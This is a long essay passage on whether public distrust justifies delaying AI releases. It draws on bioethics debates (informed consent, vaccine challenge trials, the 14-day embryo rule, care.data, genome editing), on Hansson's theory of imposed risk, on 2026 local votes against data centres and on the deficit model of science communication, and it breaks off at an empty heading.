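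The argument from trust does not by itself justify discounting distrust that comes from prejudice. A patient who stays home because her doctor is an atheist misses her treatment, just like one who stays home because her doctor once lied to her. Discounting the prejudice requires a separate principle about whose distrust should count. The same problem would arise if a developer's trust ratings fell because voters had come to associate it with a party they opposed.

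In his 2022 paper, Eyal lists proposals that would protect trust but that he calls "utterly ridiculous". One is to fire an excellent public health official because 32% of Americans wrongly believe he has a financial stake in vaccines. Another is to have spent another year testing Covid-19 vaccines because many people thought the testing was rushed. That delay closely resembles pausing a well-tested AI system to calm the public. It would have been absurd for a vaccine during a pandemic because so many people would have died waiting. Delaying a better image generator by a year would do far less harm, so the comparison doesn't rule out every pause for the sake of trust.

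### Whether deployment lowers trust

Eyal imagines a nurse alone at night with a sleeping patient who has refused a drug. The nurse could slip it into the patient's drip. The drug would probably help and leave no trace, and nobody outside the medical team would ever know. Public trust would survive, but most people would still think the nurse had wronged the patient.

Defenders of the argument reply that some secret breaches come to light, and that people would then suspect doctors of them everywhere. Eyal answers that the risk of exposure can't rule out every secret breach. If it did, a perfectly selfish and rational cheat would never cheat anyone whose trust was valuable to him, however small the chance of being caught. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defends a version of the trust argument in *Utilitarianism and informed consent*, offers a better reply, which Roache summarises. Staff who want to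 keep the public's trust must develop reliable habits of respecting consent, and people with such habits would not attempt secret breaches. This is plausible for a nurse who makes hundreds of small decisions a month, but less convincing for a company's board, which decides on a major release perhaps twice a year and has lawyers to estimate the chance of exposure.

A distrusted AI company could do the equivalent by supplying its model to another firm to sell under that firm's name. If nobody found out, trust would be unaffected, and the argument would provide no reason against the release. It would even give the company a reason to prefer the hidden release to an open one.

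Honesty can also lower trust. Eyal imagines a surgeon who admits that he will probably make a fortune if the patient agrees to an experimental operation. The patient may admire his candour or be alarmed. Years later, people may remember the money and forget that he disclosed it. Where trust is already low, even a consent form can arouse suspicion. In one set of interviews, African Americans said that hospitals used the forms to protect themselves from lawsuits, and one believed that signing meant giving up all legal rights.

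Eyal leaves it to empirical researchers to measure the overall effect of disclosure on trust. If disclosure reduced trust overall, the argument from trust would count against fully informing patients, the practice it was meant to justify. It could also count against a developer publishing the failures found in safety tests.

The case for a halt depends on whether trust would be lower after a release than after a delay. Pew's figures on confidence in AI companies have stayed flat, which gives no sign that recent releases lowered trust. But the figures are not conclusive, because trust might have risen if the companies had delayed those releases.

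### Warnings about vaccine trials

Bioethicists have argued that researchers should hold back to protect public trust. In 2020 some scientists proposed challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines, which would give young, healthy volunteers either a vaccine or a control and then deliberately expose them to the virus. Such trials need far fewer people than ordinary ones. Earl and Dawson (2020) objected in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Human Challenge Trials* that too little was known about the virus to manage the risks, and that going ahead would "imperil confidence in the research enterprise". AVAC, an American HIV-prevention group, likewise warned in its *Statement on Human Challenge Studies for COVID-19 Vaccine Development* that the trials could worsen mistrust of science.

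Eyal replied with a dilemma. If challenge trials are unethical anyway, that is reason enough to forbid them, and the warning about trust adds nothing. If they are otherwise ethical, the warning is a prediction about public opinion, and the people making it had offered hardly any evidence. What evidence there was pointed the other way:

- In a survey of 5,920 people in eight countries and territories, 75% preferred that scientists conduct challenge trials.
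- More than 40,000 people volunteered for a few dozen places in the first British study.
- In 2015 some people warned that testing an Ebola vaccine against a placebo would erode trust. A trial of that kind in Liberia then had no trouble recruiting, and trust there, or at least cooperation, rose while it was under way.

The evidence favours Eyal, although he sits, unpaid, on the advisory board of a group that campaigns for challenge trials. But it doesn't settle the critics' main fear, which was what would happen if a volunteer died, because the people surveyed had not seen a volunteer die. Eyal answers that an ordinary trial gives the vaccine to hundreds of times more people and so may be more likely to produce a serious accident. That addresses how likely an accident is, but people might react more angrily to a death from an infection that doctors had caused on purpose. He grants that research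 on risk perception makes such a reaction plausible, though surgeons who remove kidneys from living donors also harm healthy people deliberately without causing widespread mistrust.

People may also trust those who decide whether a study goes ahead more than they support the study itself. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* reports a survey of 612 people in Singapore. Only 49% agreed that the benefits of a coronavirus challenge study outweighed its risks, while 79% trusted research ethics committees to make the right decision about whether one should take place. A forecast of lost trust based only on how many people liked the idea would have missed their trust in the committees.

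Critics of the trials often cited Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer who died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. His death set the field back by years. Eyal observes that few members of the public have ever heard of him, and that regulators, not the public, halted the research. The critics are then warning scientists to avoid a trial because regulators might overreact to an accident, and Eyal replies that regulators should not overreact. He adds that such a warning can be an improper threat when it comes from someone with the power to stop the research. The same could apply to an AI regulator that told a company to hold back a sound product for fear of a backlash the regulator itself would lead. The company has no such power and might sensibly plan for the backlash anyway.

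### What a delay would achieve

Even if a release would lower trust, the developer should not necessarily wait, because waiting may not raise trust either. O'Neill, who defends informed consent as a mark of trustworthy institutions, admits that restoring trust may take more than becoming trustworthy. Eyal uses this admission to object that if low trust is a crisis, and many people do not respond to improvements, then making institutions more trustworthy would not resolve the crisis. A company could likewise spend a six-month pause repairing its safety testing and find its poll ratings unchanged. The repairs would still be worthwhile because they reduce the risk of harm. But if the company would end the pause only when trust recovered, the pause might never end.

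In the 2022 paper, Eyal advises halting only as a last resort. When something is right in itself but might upset the public, one should first explain it and look for a less upsetting form. Giving way at once can backfire, because campaigners may present the retreat as proof that they were right. Eyal also finds it disrespectful, because officials who retreat without making their case are assuming that the public is too stupid or stubborn to change its mind.

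This is good advice for a trial that is ethical, and Eyal assumes from the start that his is. An AI developer can't assume the same about its product. If it has no better evidence of safety than its own tests, people who doubt those tests are not obviously making a mistake that the company needs to correct.

### Two arguments for a compromise on embryo research

Britain and more than a dozen other countries forbid scientists to keep human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) traces the limit to a committee that the British government set up under the philosopher Mary Warnock after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. Some people held that an embryo has the full moral standing of a person from fertilisation, while others thought it had little or none and wanted research to continue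 for as long as technically possible.

The committee settled on day 14. At about that point the primitive streak, a forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, appears in the embryo, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. For years it did not restrict scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for more than about a week. In 2016 two research groups kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and some scientists and ethicists called for a longer limit.

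One of Cavaliere's two arguments for keeping to a compromise, which she calls the argument of trust, is that public trust ought to be preserved because research improves lives and can't continue without that trust. If the public strongly opposes extending the 14-day limit on embryo research, that is a reason to leave the limit alone. By the same reasoning, public approval is a reason to extend it. In a YouGov poll of 1,740 people in Britain in January 2017, 48% favoured extending the limit up to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it at 14 and 10% wanted to ban embryo research altogether. On those figures, trust is a weak reason to keep the limit.

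Cavaliere thinks the argument is sound but incomplete, because it can reduce trust to a means of keeping research going. It becomes paternalistic when scientists also assume their opponents are ignorant, because they then treat a moral disagreement as a lack of knowledge. She also argues from respect for people with conflicting values. In a democracy, they should have an equal say on matters of common concern, so policymakers should look for a compromise that takes all of them seriously.

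The two arguments have different implications for the 10% who wanted a ban. Suppose these people would keep visiting their doctors, paying their taxes and accepting new treatments whatever Parliament decided. Ignoring them would then pose no danger to research, so the argument of trust would give no reason to consider them. The argument of respect would still apply, because it rests on their standing as citizens who disagree.

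Appeals to respect also have problems. The philosopher John Harris complained that the Warnock committee gave weight to people's feelings when not all feelings are moral ones or deserve respect. The compromise also didn't satisfy everyone it was meant to respect. Three members refused to endorse the committee's recommendation on embryo research, understandably, since anyone who believes that an embryo is a person will see the two-week limit as permission to experiment on people. Cavaliere replies that the committee's job was to find rules that a divided society could live with rather than to produce the most consistent moral view. Its compromise also allowed research that many opponents wanted to ban, so respecting people who object to a technology doesn't automatically mean halting it.

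The argument from respect applies to only some of the opposition to AI companies. It fits disagreements about values, such as whether a machine should ever decide an asylum claim. It fits poorly when people suspect that a company has faked its safety tests. The company either did or didn't, so a compromise between the two beliefs would make no sense, and those people need evidence instead. Whether a developer also needs the public's permission is a separate question.

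### Seeking trust without deserving it

Institutions that value trust for its benefits may stop asking whether they deserve it. Yarborough (2025) makes this charge against his own profession in *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust*. He observes that research leaders tend to talk about trust after a scandal and lose interest once the scandal fades. In 2010, for example, the director of the US National Institutes of Health called public trust "just essential" after reports that a leading psychiatrist had not disclosed his financial ties to drug companies. Yarborough suspects that institutions care more about enjoying trust than about deserving it, because they attend to it mainly when they are in danger of losing its benefits.

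Meanwhile, trust has stayed high. In December 2021, 78% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in medical researchers, down from 87% in January 2019, and later polls show a recovery. Yet Yarborough cites an estimate that up to 85% of the resources spent on biomedical research are wasted because studies are badly designed, wrongly analysed, misleadingly reported or redundant. If that is even roughly right, much of the trust is misplaced. Ten years after the Pennsylvania trial, Jesse Gelsinger's father Paul said he would never trust the system again, because "The system's not trustworthy yet". Yarborough, who has spent decades in research and its oversight, thinks he was right.

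The evidence about motives is thin. Organisations neglect many things they care about until something goes wrong, and Yarborough says only that institutions "may" care more about enjoying trust. But his proposed rule, that nobody should ask for the public's trust without being confident of deserving it, doesn't depend on their motives. He compares an institution that breaks the rule to a charity that collects donations and never checks whether its work does any good. For Yarborough, confidence requires effective and open accountability, so a company can't meet the standard just by feeling sure of itself.

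A developer would break this rule if it responded to bad polls with an advertising campaign before finding out whether the critics were right, even if its product later proved safe. A pause could also break the rule. If a company stops for three months to let the headlines fade, then releases the same system with the same tests, it hasn't learned whether it deserves trust.

### When trust favours waiting

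Some invented figures show when concern for trust would favour a delay. Suppose a system produces 100 units of benefit a year if everyone who could gain from it uses it, and that it will be useful for five years. If the developer releases it now, distrust will keep some of those people away for the whole period.

| Choice | Total benefit if distrust keeps a fifth away | Total benefit if distrust keeps half away |
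|---|---|---|
| Release now | 400 | 250 |
| Release now with a campaign that immediately wins back half of them | 450 | 375 |
| Wait a year, which wins back all of them | 400 | 400 |
| Wait a year, with an even chance of winning back all of them and otherwise none | 360 | 300 |

Waiting is the best choice only when distrust keeps half of the people away and the delay is certain to bring them all back. In every other case the campaign does better because it doesn't lose a year of use. The figures leave out any harm the system might do, and a real developer would have to guess most of them. They would also be the same for an honest campaign and a dishonest one that won back the same number of people.

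The argument from trust gives a developer a prudential reason to halt or to reassure the public, depending on which is expected to work. It gives the people who distrust the developer no right to be heard. Their doubts matter only because benefits are lost when they stay away, and if a lower price brought them back, the developer would have no further reason to listen. Eyal makes a similar objection about medicine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, arguing that a doctor who operates on a woman without her consent wrongs her, and not only the future patients who will suffer if trust in doctors declines. If members of the public are owed a say over a new technology, they are owed it even when the developer would lose no customers by ignoring them.

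## Public permission and the social licence

The main reason to give the public a say over a technology is that it may put them at risk. If people may refuse a risk that someone else wants to impose on them, a developer has to take their refusal seriously even when the developer could ignore it without consequence. Their refusal would count even if their fears were mistaken.

### The argument from imposed risk

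Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of harm without their permission, unless there is a special justification.
2. Deploying a powerful AI system exposes people to such a risk, including people who never use it.
3. The public has refused permission.
4. A refusal counts even if the people refusing have misjudged the risk.
5. Without a special justification, the developer should therefore not deploy.

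Pollsters rarely ask about a particular release, so a developer with low trust ratings often can't tell from polls whether it lacks public permission.

Under the rule of informed consent, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if she refuses only because she overestimates the dangers. A public's mistaken refusal of an AI system might also count, but the patient decides only for herself, while the public also decides for people who want the system. The comparison is therefore a much better argument for a right to refuse to have a system used on oneself than for a right to stop its release.

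The argument also depends on there being some risk. Suppose residents object to a phone mast because they think it will give them a virus. The mast can't do that, so the phone company isn't exposing them to the danger they fear, and a right against imposed risk gives them no grounds to refuse it. A mistaken fear can support a refusal on this argument only if it exaggerates a real risk.

But somebody has to decide which fears are groundless, and experts can get this wrong. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out that for a lay person, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose experts put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million, but a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that they are wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. She would be reasoning correctly if she put the overall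 risk at about eleven in a million, eleven times the experts' estimate.

### Why a veto for everyone would not work

If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed, almost all activity would have to stop. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die in an accident, so each resident could forbid the others to drive. Residents could also forbid one another to heat their homes with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Large numbers make agreement nearly impossible even among easy-going people. If each of 1,000 residents has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a project, the chance that nobody objects is about 1 in 23,000.

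The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with the obvious repair, which is to ignore very small risks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains, people who believe in strong individual rights hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Because they recognise no minimum size for a harm that is certain, they have no principled way to set a minimum for a harm that is merely possible. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that philosophers have focused on rights when the puzzles call for a better account of risk.

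Other philosophers replace actual consent with the consent people would give under fair conditions. They imagine people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. John Rawls thought such people would choose the society whose worst-off members do best. John Harsanyi thought they would weigh every position by its likelihood. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, each chooser would allow for a 20% chance of becoming one. An AI system that made nearly everyone richer and the poorest slightly poorer could therefore pass Harsanyi's test and fail Rawls's. Hypothetical consent can't settle a dispute over deployment if philosophers disagree about what the choosers would accept.

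### Hansson's fair shares

Hansson keeps the right not to be put at risk but allows other considerations to override it. He then tries five rules in turn to determine when they do.

| A person may be put at risk only if ... | Hansson's difficulty with the rule |
|---|---|
| 1. a greater benefit to someone outweighs the risk | It lets some people endanger others for their own gain |
| 2. a greater benefit to her outweighs the risk | It would stop road traffic, since she gains nothing from most strangers' driving |
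| 3. she benefits in that way, or she and others accept the same risk under a system that benefits her | Drivers can trade risks with drivers, but people who live near different factories can't trade theirs |
| 4. the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and end up barely better off than outside society |
| 5. the risk belongs to an equitable system of that kind | None; this is his preliminary proposal |

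Professional risk analysts use roughly the opening rule, but Hansson rejects it, using the example of a gas leak. A factory can send in its only qualified repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying. Or it can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, or ten expected deaths. Comparing expected deaths favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one man.

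To apply Hansson's final rule to AI, suppose a data centre, a warehouse of computers that runs AI systems, is planned for a town. Each year it would bring the country $100 million in benefits and cost its neighbours $20 million in noise, pollution and higher bills, while they received $5 million in wages and taxes. A risk analyst who compared only the totals would approve it. Hansson would ask whether the neighbours, who would lose $15 million, gain at least as much from risks that other people bear for them, such as living near a port or a power station. If they don't, the country must compensate them or build the data centre elsewhere.

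Hansson's rule turns a veto into a claim to fair treatment, which makes the original argument much weaker. A wise dictator could share out risks and benefits perfectly without asking anyone, so the rule doesn't by itself give people a say. In practice they need one, because they disagree about what is fair and the company that profits is a poor judge. Hansson also leaves "equitable" to be defined later. Defining it is most of the problem for AI, since nobody yet knows how large the gains and losses will be or who will get them.

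### Permission through legitimate institutions

Democracies deal with this disagreement by asking people to accept a procedure instead of each risk. A driver's neighbours never agreed to her car, but they could vote for the legislature that set the speed limit, they can campaign to lower it, and they can sue her if she hits them. On the democratic account, the legislature gives permission on everyone's behalf, and people on the losing side have still had their say.

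An AI developer can rarely claim permission of this kind. If no legislature has considered whether systems like its own should be released, the release is legal only because nobody has forbidden it, which does not amount to permission. Legislatures also answer to their own voters, while a system on the web reaches people in countries that had no part in the decision. Even an explicit law may not be enough, as English health officials discovered when they tried to collect the nation's medical records.

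### From professions and mines to medical data

A social licence is society's informal permission for an activity, beyond the requirement that it be legal. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, trace the idea partly to the American sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote in the 1950s that society gives some occupations a licence to do things that other people may not. Members of these occupations then claim a mandate to decide how those things should be done. Surgeons, for example, may cut people open, and they largely set the standards of good surgery.

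Writers on corporate responsibility later spoke of a "social licence to operate", meaning what society expects of a company beyond obeying the law. Their usual example is mining in Australia. A mining company with every permit it needs can still face protests, costly delays and new restrictions if people turn against it.

In the mining version, having a social licence can mean little more than that no trouble is expected, and a company could secure it by paying off the loudest critics. In medicine, writers usually mean something that an organisation ought to have whether or not anyone makes trouble. Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021), in *The social licence for data-intensive health research*, found only nine biomedical publications that described the concept. Only three of the definitions in those publications specified who grants the licence, and Muller and colleagues concluded that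 its requirements "remain vague".

Some researchers had already used a similar idea to argue for fewer restrictions. In 2006 Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences complained that the officials guarding patients' records were more cautious than patients were. Carter and colleagues read this as, in effect, a claim that the social licence allowed more than the regulators did. A few years later, the government acted on a similar assumption.

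### care.data

General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the National Health Service (NHS), keep records of their patients' routine consultations. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 set up a public body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, with the power to obtain identifiable records from GPs, whose contracts obliged them to hand these over unless a patient opted out. Under a scheme called care.data, the centre would collect records of most routine consultations every month. Officials listed six aims, most of which concerned better care and better-run services. The sixth was economic growth, which they hoped to achieve by making England the world's default location for research on health services.

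According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation* (Laurie, 2016), NHS England sent the leaflet *Better Information Means Better Care* to 26.5 million households. It was addressed to households rather than to patients by name, so people could easily mistake it for junk mail. The leaflet mentioned care.data only to direct readers to a website, and it had no opt-out form. It described the benefits of sharing records but not the risks, although the information centre had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases.

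Within weeks, patients and doctors were protesting against secrecy and weak oversight, and many feared that companies, including insurers, would get hold of the records. NHS England suspended the scheme for six months in February 2014 and closed it in 2016.

Carter and colleagues identify three defects. One was a lack of "warrants of trust", their term for signs that reassure people that a process is legitimate and that somebody will protect them. Volunteers for medical studies rarely absorb every detail of a consent form, but the form and the professionals who recruit them provide this reassurance. An anonymous leaflet, with no consent form and no account of the risks, did not reassure people in this way.

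Care.data also went against what patients expected of their GPs. People tell a GP things they would tell nobody else because the GP has a duty to keep them confidential. The scheme required GPs to pass patients' records to a central body every month. This was lawful, since patients do not legally own their records, but many patients had never thought of their relationship with their GP in that way.

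The remaining problem was doubt that the scheme served the public good. People who give their data to research generally expect it to help other patients. Officials had tied this research to economic growth and had not explained who would use the records or on what terms, so patients had reason to wonder whether somebody would profit at their expense.

Carter and colleagues are explaining the scheme's failure after the event. They say they are not judging its rights and wrongs, and they can't show which defect did the most damage or whether a better leaflet would have saved the scheme. They contrast it with a Scottish programme that worked within existing law, consulted the public and matched its safeguards to the risks of each project. The comparison is loose because the Scottish programme judged proposals one at a time. Laurie had also co-written a paper on that programme.

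Even so, the case supports their conclusion that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy". It doesn't show that the objectors were right, since an outcry can also stop a good scheme. care.data had an Act of Parliament behind it, a public body to run it and a right to opt out. An AI developer that can say only that its release breaks no law has a weaker claim to legitimacy. The leaflet also shows that an opt-out is weak evidence of public permission if many people don't know they have one. A company makes much the same mistake when it changes its terms of service to let it train models on customers' messages and announces this in an email few of them open.

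### Whose permission

The people affected by care.data were easy to identify because they were the patients of English GPs. With AI, it is less clear who "the public" is. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it. One person can have several of these roles. A chatbot's paying users benefit and bear some risk, and they have made some decision by subscribing. A company's executives decide and benefit. Someone whose voice a fraudster clones with the company's software bears the risk but neither benefits nor decides.

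Users' choices are good evidence of permission only where the risk stays with users. When the risk spreads to people living nearby, to a whole country or across borders, more people have a claim to a say. But the larger the group, the more of its members have little at stake, and they can outvote those with a lot at stake.

### When towns voted on data centres

People who live near data centres have recently been able to vote against them. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states, according to the CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters chose the restrictive option in 40. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development, and that citizens, not officials, had introduced more than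 half of the measures.

Only five of the 27 restrictive measures that passed were full bans, according to Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Twelve were partial bans, three were six-month moratoriums and two expressed opposition. The others set zoning rules or required a public vote on very large projects. Mahoney therefore overstates the results in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

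The one result that counted as a win for the industry, in Harwood, was a vote against a procedure that would have given residents more of a say, not a vote for a data centre. Residents rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a proposal to require an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large development. It would not have affected the data centre already coming to the city. The mayor opposed the proposal, saying it would have been a financial burden on so small a city and would have affected other businesses too. A supporter said the existing project had "blindsided" residents.

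These votes are better evidence of opposition to data centres than of opposition to AI. Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and someone who votes against a data centre can still use a chatbot. Residents have a strong claim over what gets built near them because they bear the burdens while most of the benefits go elsewhere, but that gives them no special claim over whether a company may release a model that runs in another state.

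Local refusals also raise the veto problem again. If every town refused data centres, there would be nowhere to put the computers that people in all of those towns use. Mahoney describes the opposite danger, that companies will build where residents have the least power to refuse. Data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and Black environmental groups have long demanded both a say over such sites and protection from their pollution. Under Hansson's rule, a country that wants data centres has to spread the burdens fairly or pay the people who bear them, and it does neither by leaving each town to deal with the companies alone.

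Sometimes a state's public agrees with its towns. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. A statewide pause would stop companies from moving to the next town, but it would also bind any towns that wanted the jobs and tax revenue.

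### "Broad societal consensus" on genome editing

Scientists sought permission for heritable genome editing from a much larger public. If doctors edit the genes of an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell, the resulting child can pass the changes on to later generations. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on human genome editing in Washington. The organising committee published its conclusions in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015).

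The committee said that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application", as *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes it. Regulators would also have to oversee any use.

This wording doesn't specify whether the society is one country or all of humanity, how large a majority makes a consensus, or who would announce that one existed. A clinic that wanted to comply would not know what to do. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, called the committee's conclusion "inconclusive" in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*.

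The condition could also amount to a permanent ban. Suppose a consensus means 80% support, and 60% of people favour an application while 40% oppose it. There is no consensus either way, but the committee's rule favours the opponents by requiring doctors to wait. People who believe that an embryo is a person are unlikely to change their minds, and in many countries there may be enough of them to prevent a consensus indefinitely. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research could well have failed the same test, because some people opposed all such research.

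The committee partly guarded against this. Its condition applies to each "proposed application", so people could agree on preventing a fatal childhood disease while still disagreeing about making children taller. It also said that the question "should be revisited on a regular basis" as knowledge and social views changed. But if every review requires consensus, the answer may be the same each time.

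Requiring near-consensus makes most sense when going ahead would be much harder to undo than waiting, which is truer of heritable changes than of most software. Some campaigners have asked for a similar condition, "strong public buy-in", before anyone builds AI that far exceeds human abilities. For an ordinary product, requiring near-consensus would let a determined minority block it for everyone else.

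### A licence with no issuer, threshold or appeal

Unlike a driving licence, a social licence has no issuing office, no test with a pass mark and no appeal process for a company that loses it. An AI company that wanted one would have nowhere to apply, and its critics could always say that it had not yet done enough.

As a partial answer, Carter and colleagues propose judging an organisation by how it behaves instead of by how many people support it. They do not require unanimity, but as a minimum they ask for genuine two-way discussion, not a publicity campaign for a decision already made. Reasonable citizens should be able to see both the decision and the way it was reached as defensible, even if they disagree. An organisation should also give something back to the people it relies on, avoid exploiting them and serve the public good. A developer can check its own plans against these standards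 without waiting for a poll. However, the standards are loose enough that a company could judge itself too favourably, so somebody else needs to check too.

When a refusal is meant to bind a company, a formal vote is fairer than an informal licence, because everyone can know the rules beforehand. Such a vote can still end in a legal dispute, as it did in Trenton, Ohio. In November about 80% of voters there backed a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis was already building one that would need 250. According to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026), the city had certified in December 2025 that the site could be used for a data centre, and Prologis says it has since spent more than $42 million. On 12 November Prologis sued the city in federal court, arguing that the ban could not lawfully apply to a project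 the city had already approved.

So in Trenton the decision to refuse lay with the voters, required a majority and could be appealed in court. But the refusal came late. The company had relied on an official permission, and even people who think the town was entitled to refuse may think it should have done so before the digging began. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners dealt with the same problem by judging a data centre under the zoning rules in force when its developers applied, and approved it despite residents' objections.

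Formal rules can also prevent the public from voting. Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules* describes a ruling in Frederick County, Maryland, where residents had hoped to vote on a zone for data centres. The judge agreed with developers that, under the county's charter, the ordinance creating the zone was not the kind of law that voters could put to a referendum. If a company then cited the lack of a vote as proof of public support, its evidence would be weak.

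A developer and a regulator should use a social licence differently. A developer can treat the lack of one as a reason to wait or change its plans, since it needs nobody's permission to hold back. A regulator that blocked a release for this reason alone would be punishing the developer for failing to meet a standard that nobody had defined. The regulator should first turn the public's objections into a rule that developers can read in advance and challenge in court.

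### Minorities who need the technology

A fair vote can still produce an unfair result. Suppose 70% of a country's adults want to ban software that identifies objects through a phone's camera, because they dislike having cameras pointed at them. The minority includes blind people who use the software to cross the road and read medicine labels. If the majority gets its way, blind people lose far more than the majority gains.

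Nobody has to invent such software for blind people, so there is some force to the reply that a ban only withholds a benefit from them and does not impose a risk. But once a company is willing to supply the software, a government that blocks it is making their lives more dangerous and needs to justify this to them. On Hansson's view, the majority's own protection has to be part of a system that also treats blind people fairly. A ban on software they depend on, with nothing offered in its place, would hardly meet that condition.

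If a product endangers almost nobody except the adults who choose it, their informed consent should be enough, and other people's dislike of its maker is a poor reason to stop them. If it endangers others, they have a claim to a say, but the needs of the minority are a reason to look for a narrower release before refusing altogether. For instance, the makers of the camera software could supply it only to registered blind users and prevent it from storing pictures of passers-by.

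A majority can wrong people by approving a technology as well as by refusing it. If most voters in a state want cheap computing, their legislature may allow a data centre beside a few thousand people who voted against it. Those people lost the vote, but they still have a claim to compensation, quieter machinery or a different site.

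## Persuading a sceptical public

A developer facing hostile public opinion can try persuasion, which here means trying to change what people think of its product, release date and safeguards without changing any of them. If the developer changes the release because of what people tell it, it has gone beyond persuasion.

### Ways to win people over

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that answers medical questions, and most people say they would not trust it.

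| Method | How it works | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives people facts they can weigh for themselves | Publish the chatbot's error rate beside that of family doctors |
| Advertising | Shows the product in an attractive light, with no attempt at completeness | Film a worried father getting good advice at three in the morning |
| Offering benefits | Makes the deployment worth more to people, whatever they think of the company | Pay for a new clinic in the town where it runs its trial |
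| Manipulating | Gets round people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness | Hide the error rate for children, or hire actors to pose as grateful patients |

Real campaigns mix these methods. A company can manipulate people even with a true error rate if it publishes the rate only for the illnesses its chatbot handles best. Offering benefits differs from the other methods because a town can accept the clinic as part of a bargain and still distrust the company.

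### The deficit model

A company that tries to win trust by informing people usually assumes that they distrust it because they know too little. Sociologists call this assumption the deficit model and commonly trace it to *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report by a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The committee, led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, thought that hostility to science weakened British industry and told scientists they had a duty to explain their work.

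One of its examples shows how the deficit model can go wrong. The committee observed that a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm from the whooping-cough vaccine alarmed many parents, yet couples with a known genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having an abnormal child. It took this as a sign that people needed a better grasp of risk. But the two groups may have reacted differently partly because they had different things at stake. A couple who refuse the 1 in 10 chance may have to go without a child, while parents who refuse a vaccine still have theirs.

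Bodmer's committee was more careful than its reputation suggests. It expected better understanding to improve public decisions, though "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", and it denied that understanding would automatically produce a consensus. Nerlich (2017) reread the report and found nothing in it that denigrated the public. A 1988 article, one of the earliest to discuss the deficit model, refers to the report but does not quote it.

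In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the model for treating the public as passive recipients of expert knowledge, as the Royal Society recounts in its 2026 follow-up to Bodmer. British institutions then turned towards dialogue, but Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, complained that they often used it as another way to win trust.

### How far knowledge goes with approval

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Respondents answered quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and gave their opinions of science in general or of a particular technology. Among people of the same age, sex and education, those who knew more were slightly more favourable (standardised coefficient 0.08). On average, someone who knows more science than 84% of the population would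 be more favourable to it than about 53%.

The average hides differences between subjects. The coefficient between general knowledge and attitudes was 0.14 for science as a whole, about zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowing some biology and genetics was associated with a better opinion of modified food, with a modelled coefficient of about 0.07. A company hoping to reassure people with facts should therefore expect little from general lessons in how AI works and perhaps a bit more from facts about the product in dispute.

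Knowledge is still related to attitudes towards science. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero to their data, the overall coefficient fell only to 0.05. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive link between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries. Neither study can show that knowledge causes approval, since people who already like science may learn more about it.

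Both studies also measured attitudes to science, and people can think well of science but poorly of the company selling it. According to the Royal Society's follow-up, 87% of people in Britain trust scientists who work for universities, but fewer trust those who work in industry or government. People doubt the employer's motives, and presumably hardly anyone thinks industrial scientists know less than academic ones, so teaching the public more science would not remove the distrust.

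### An experiment on nanotechnology

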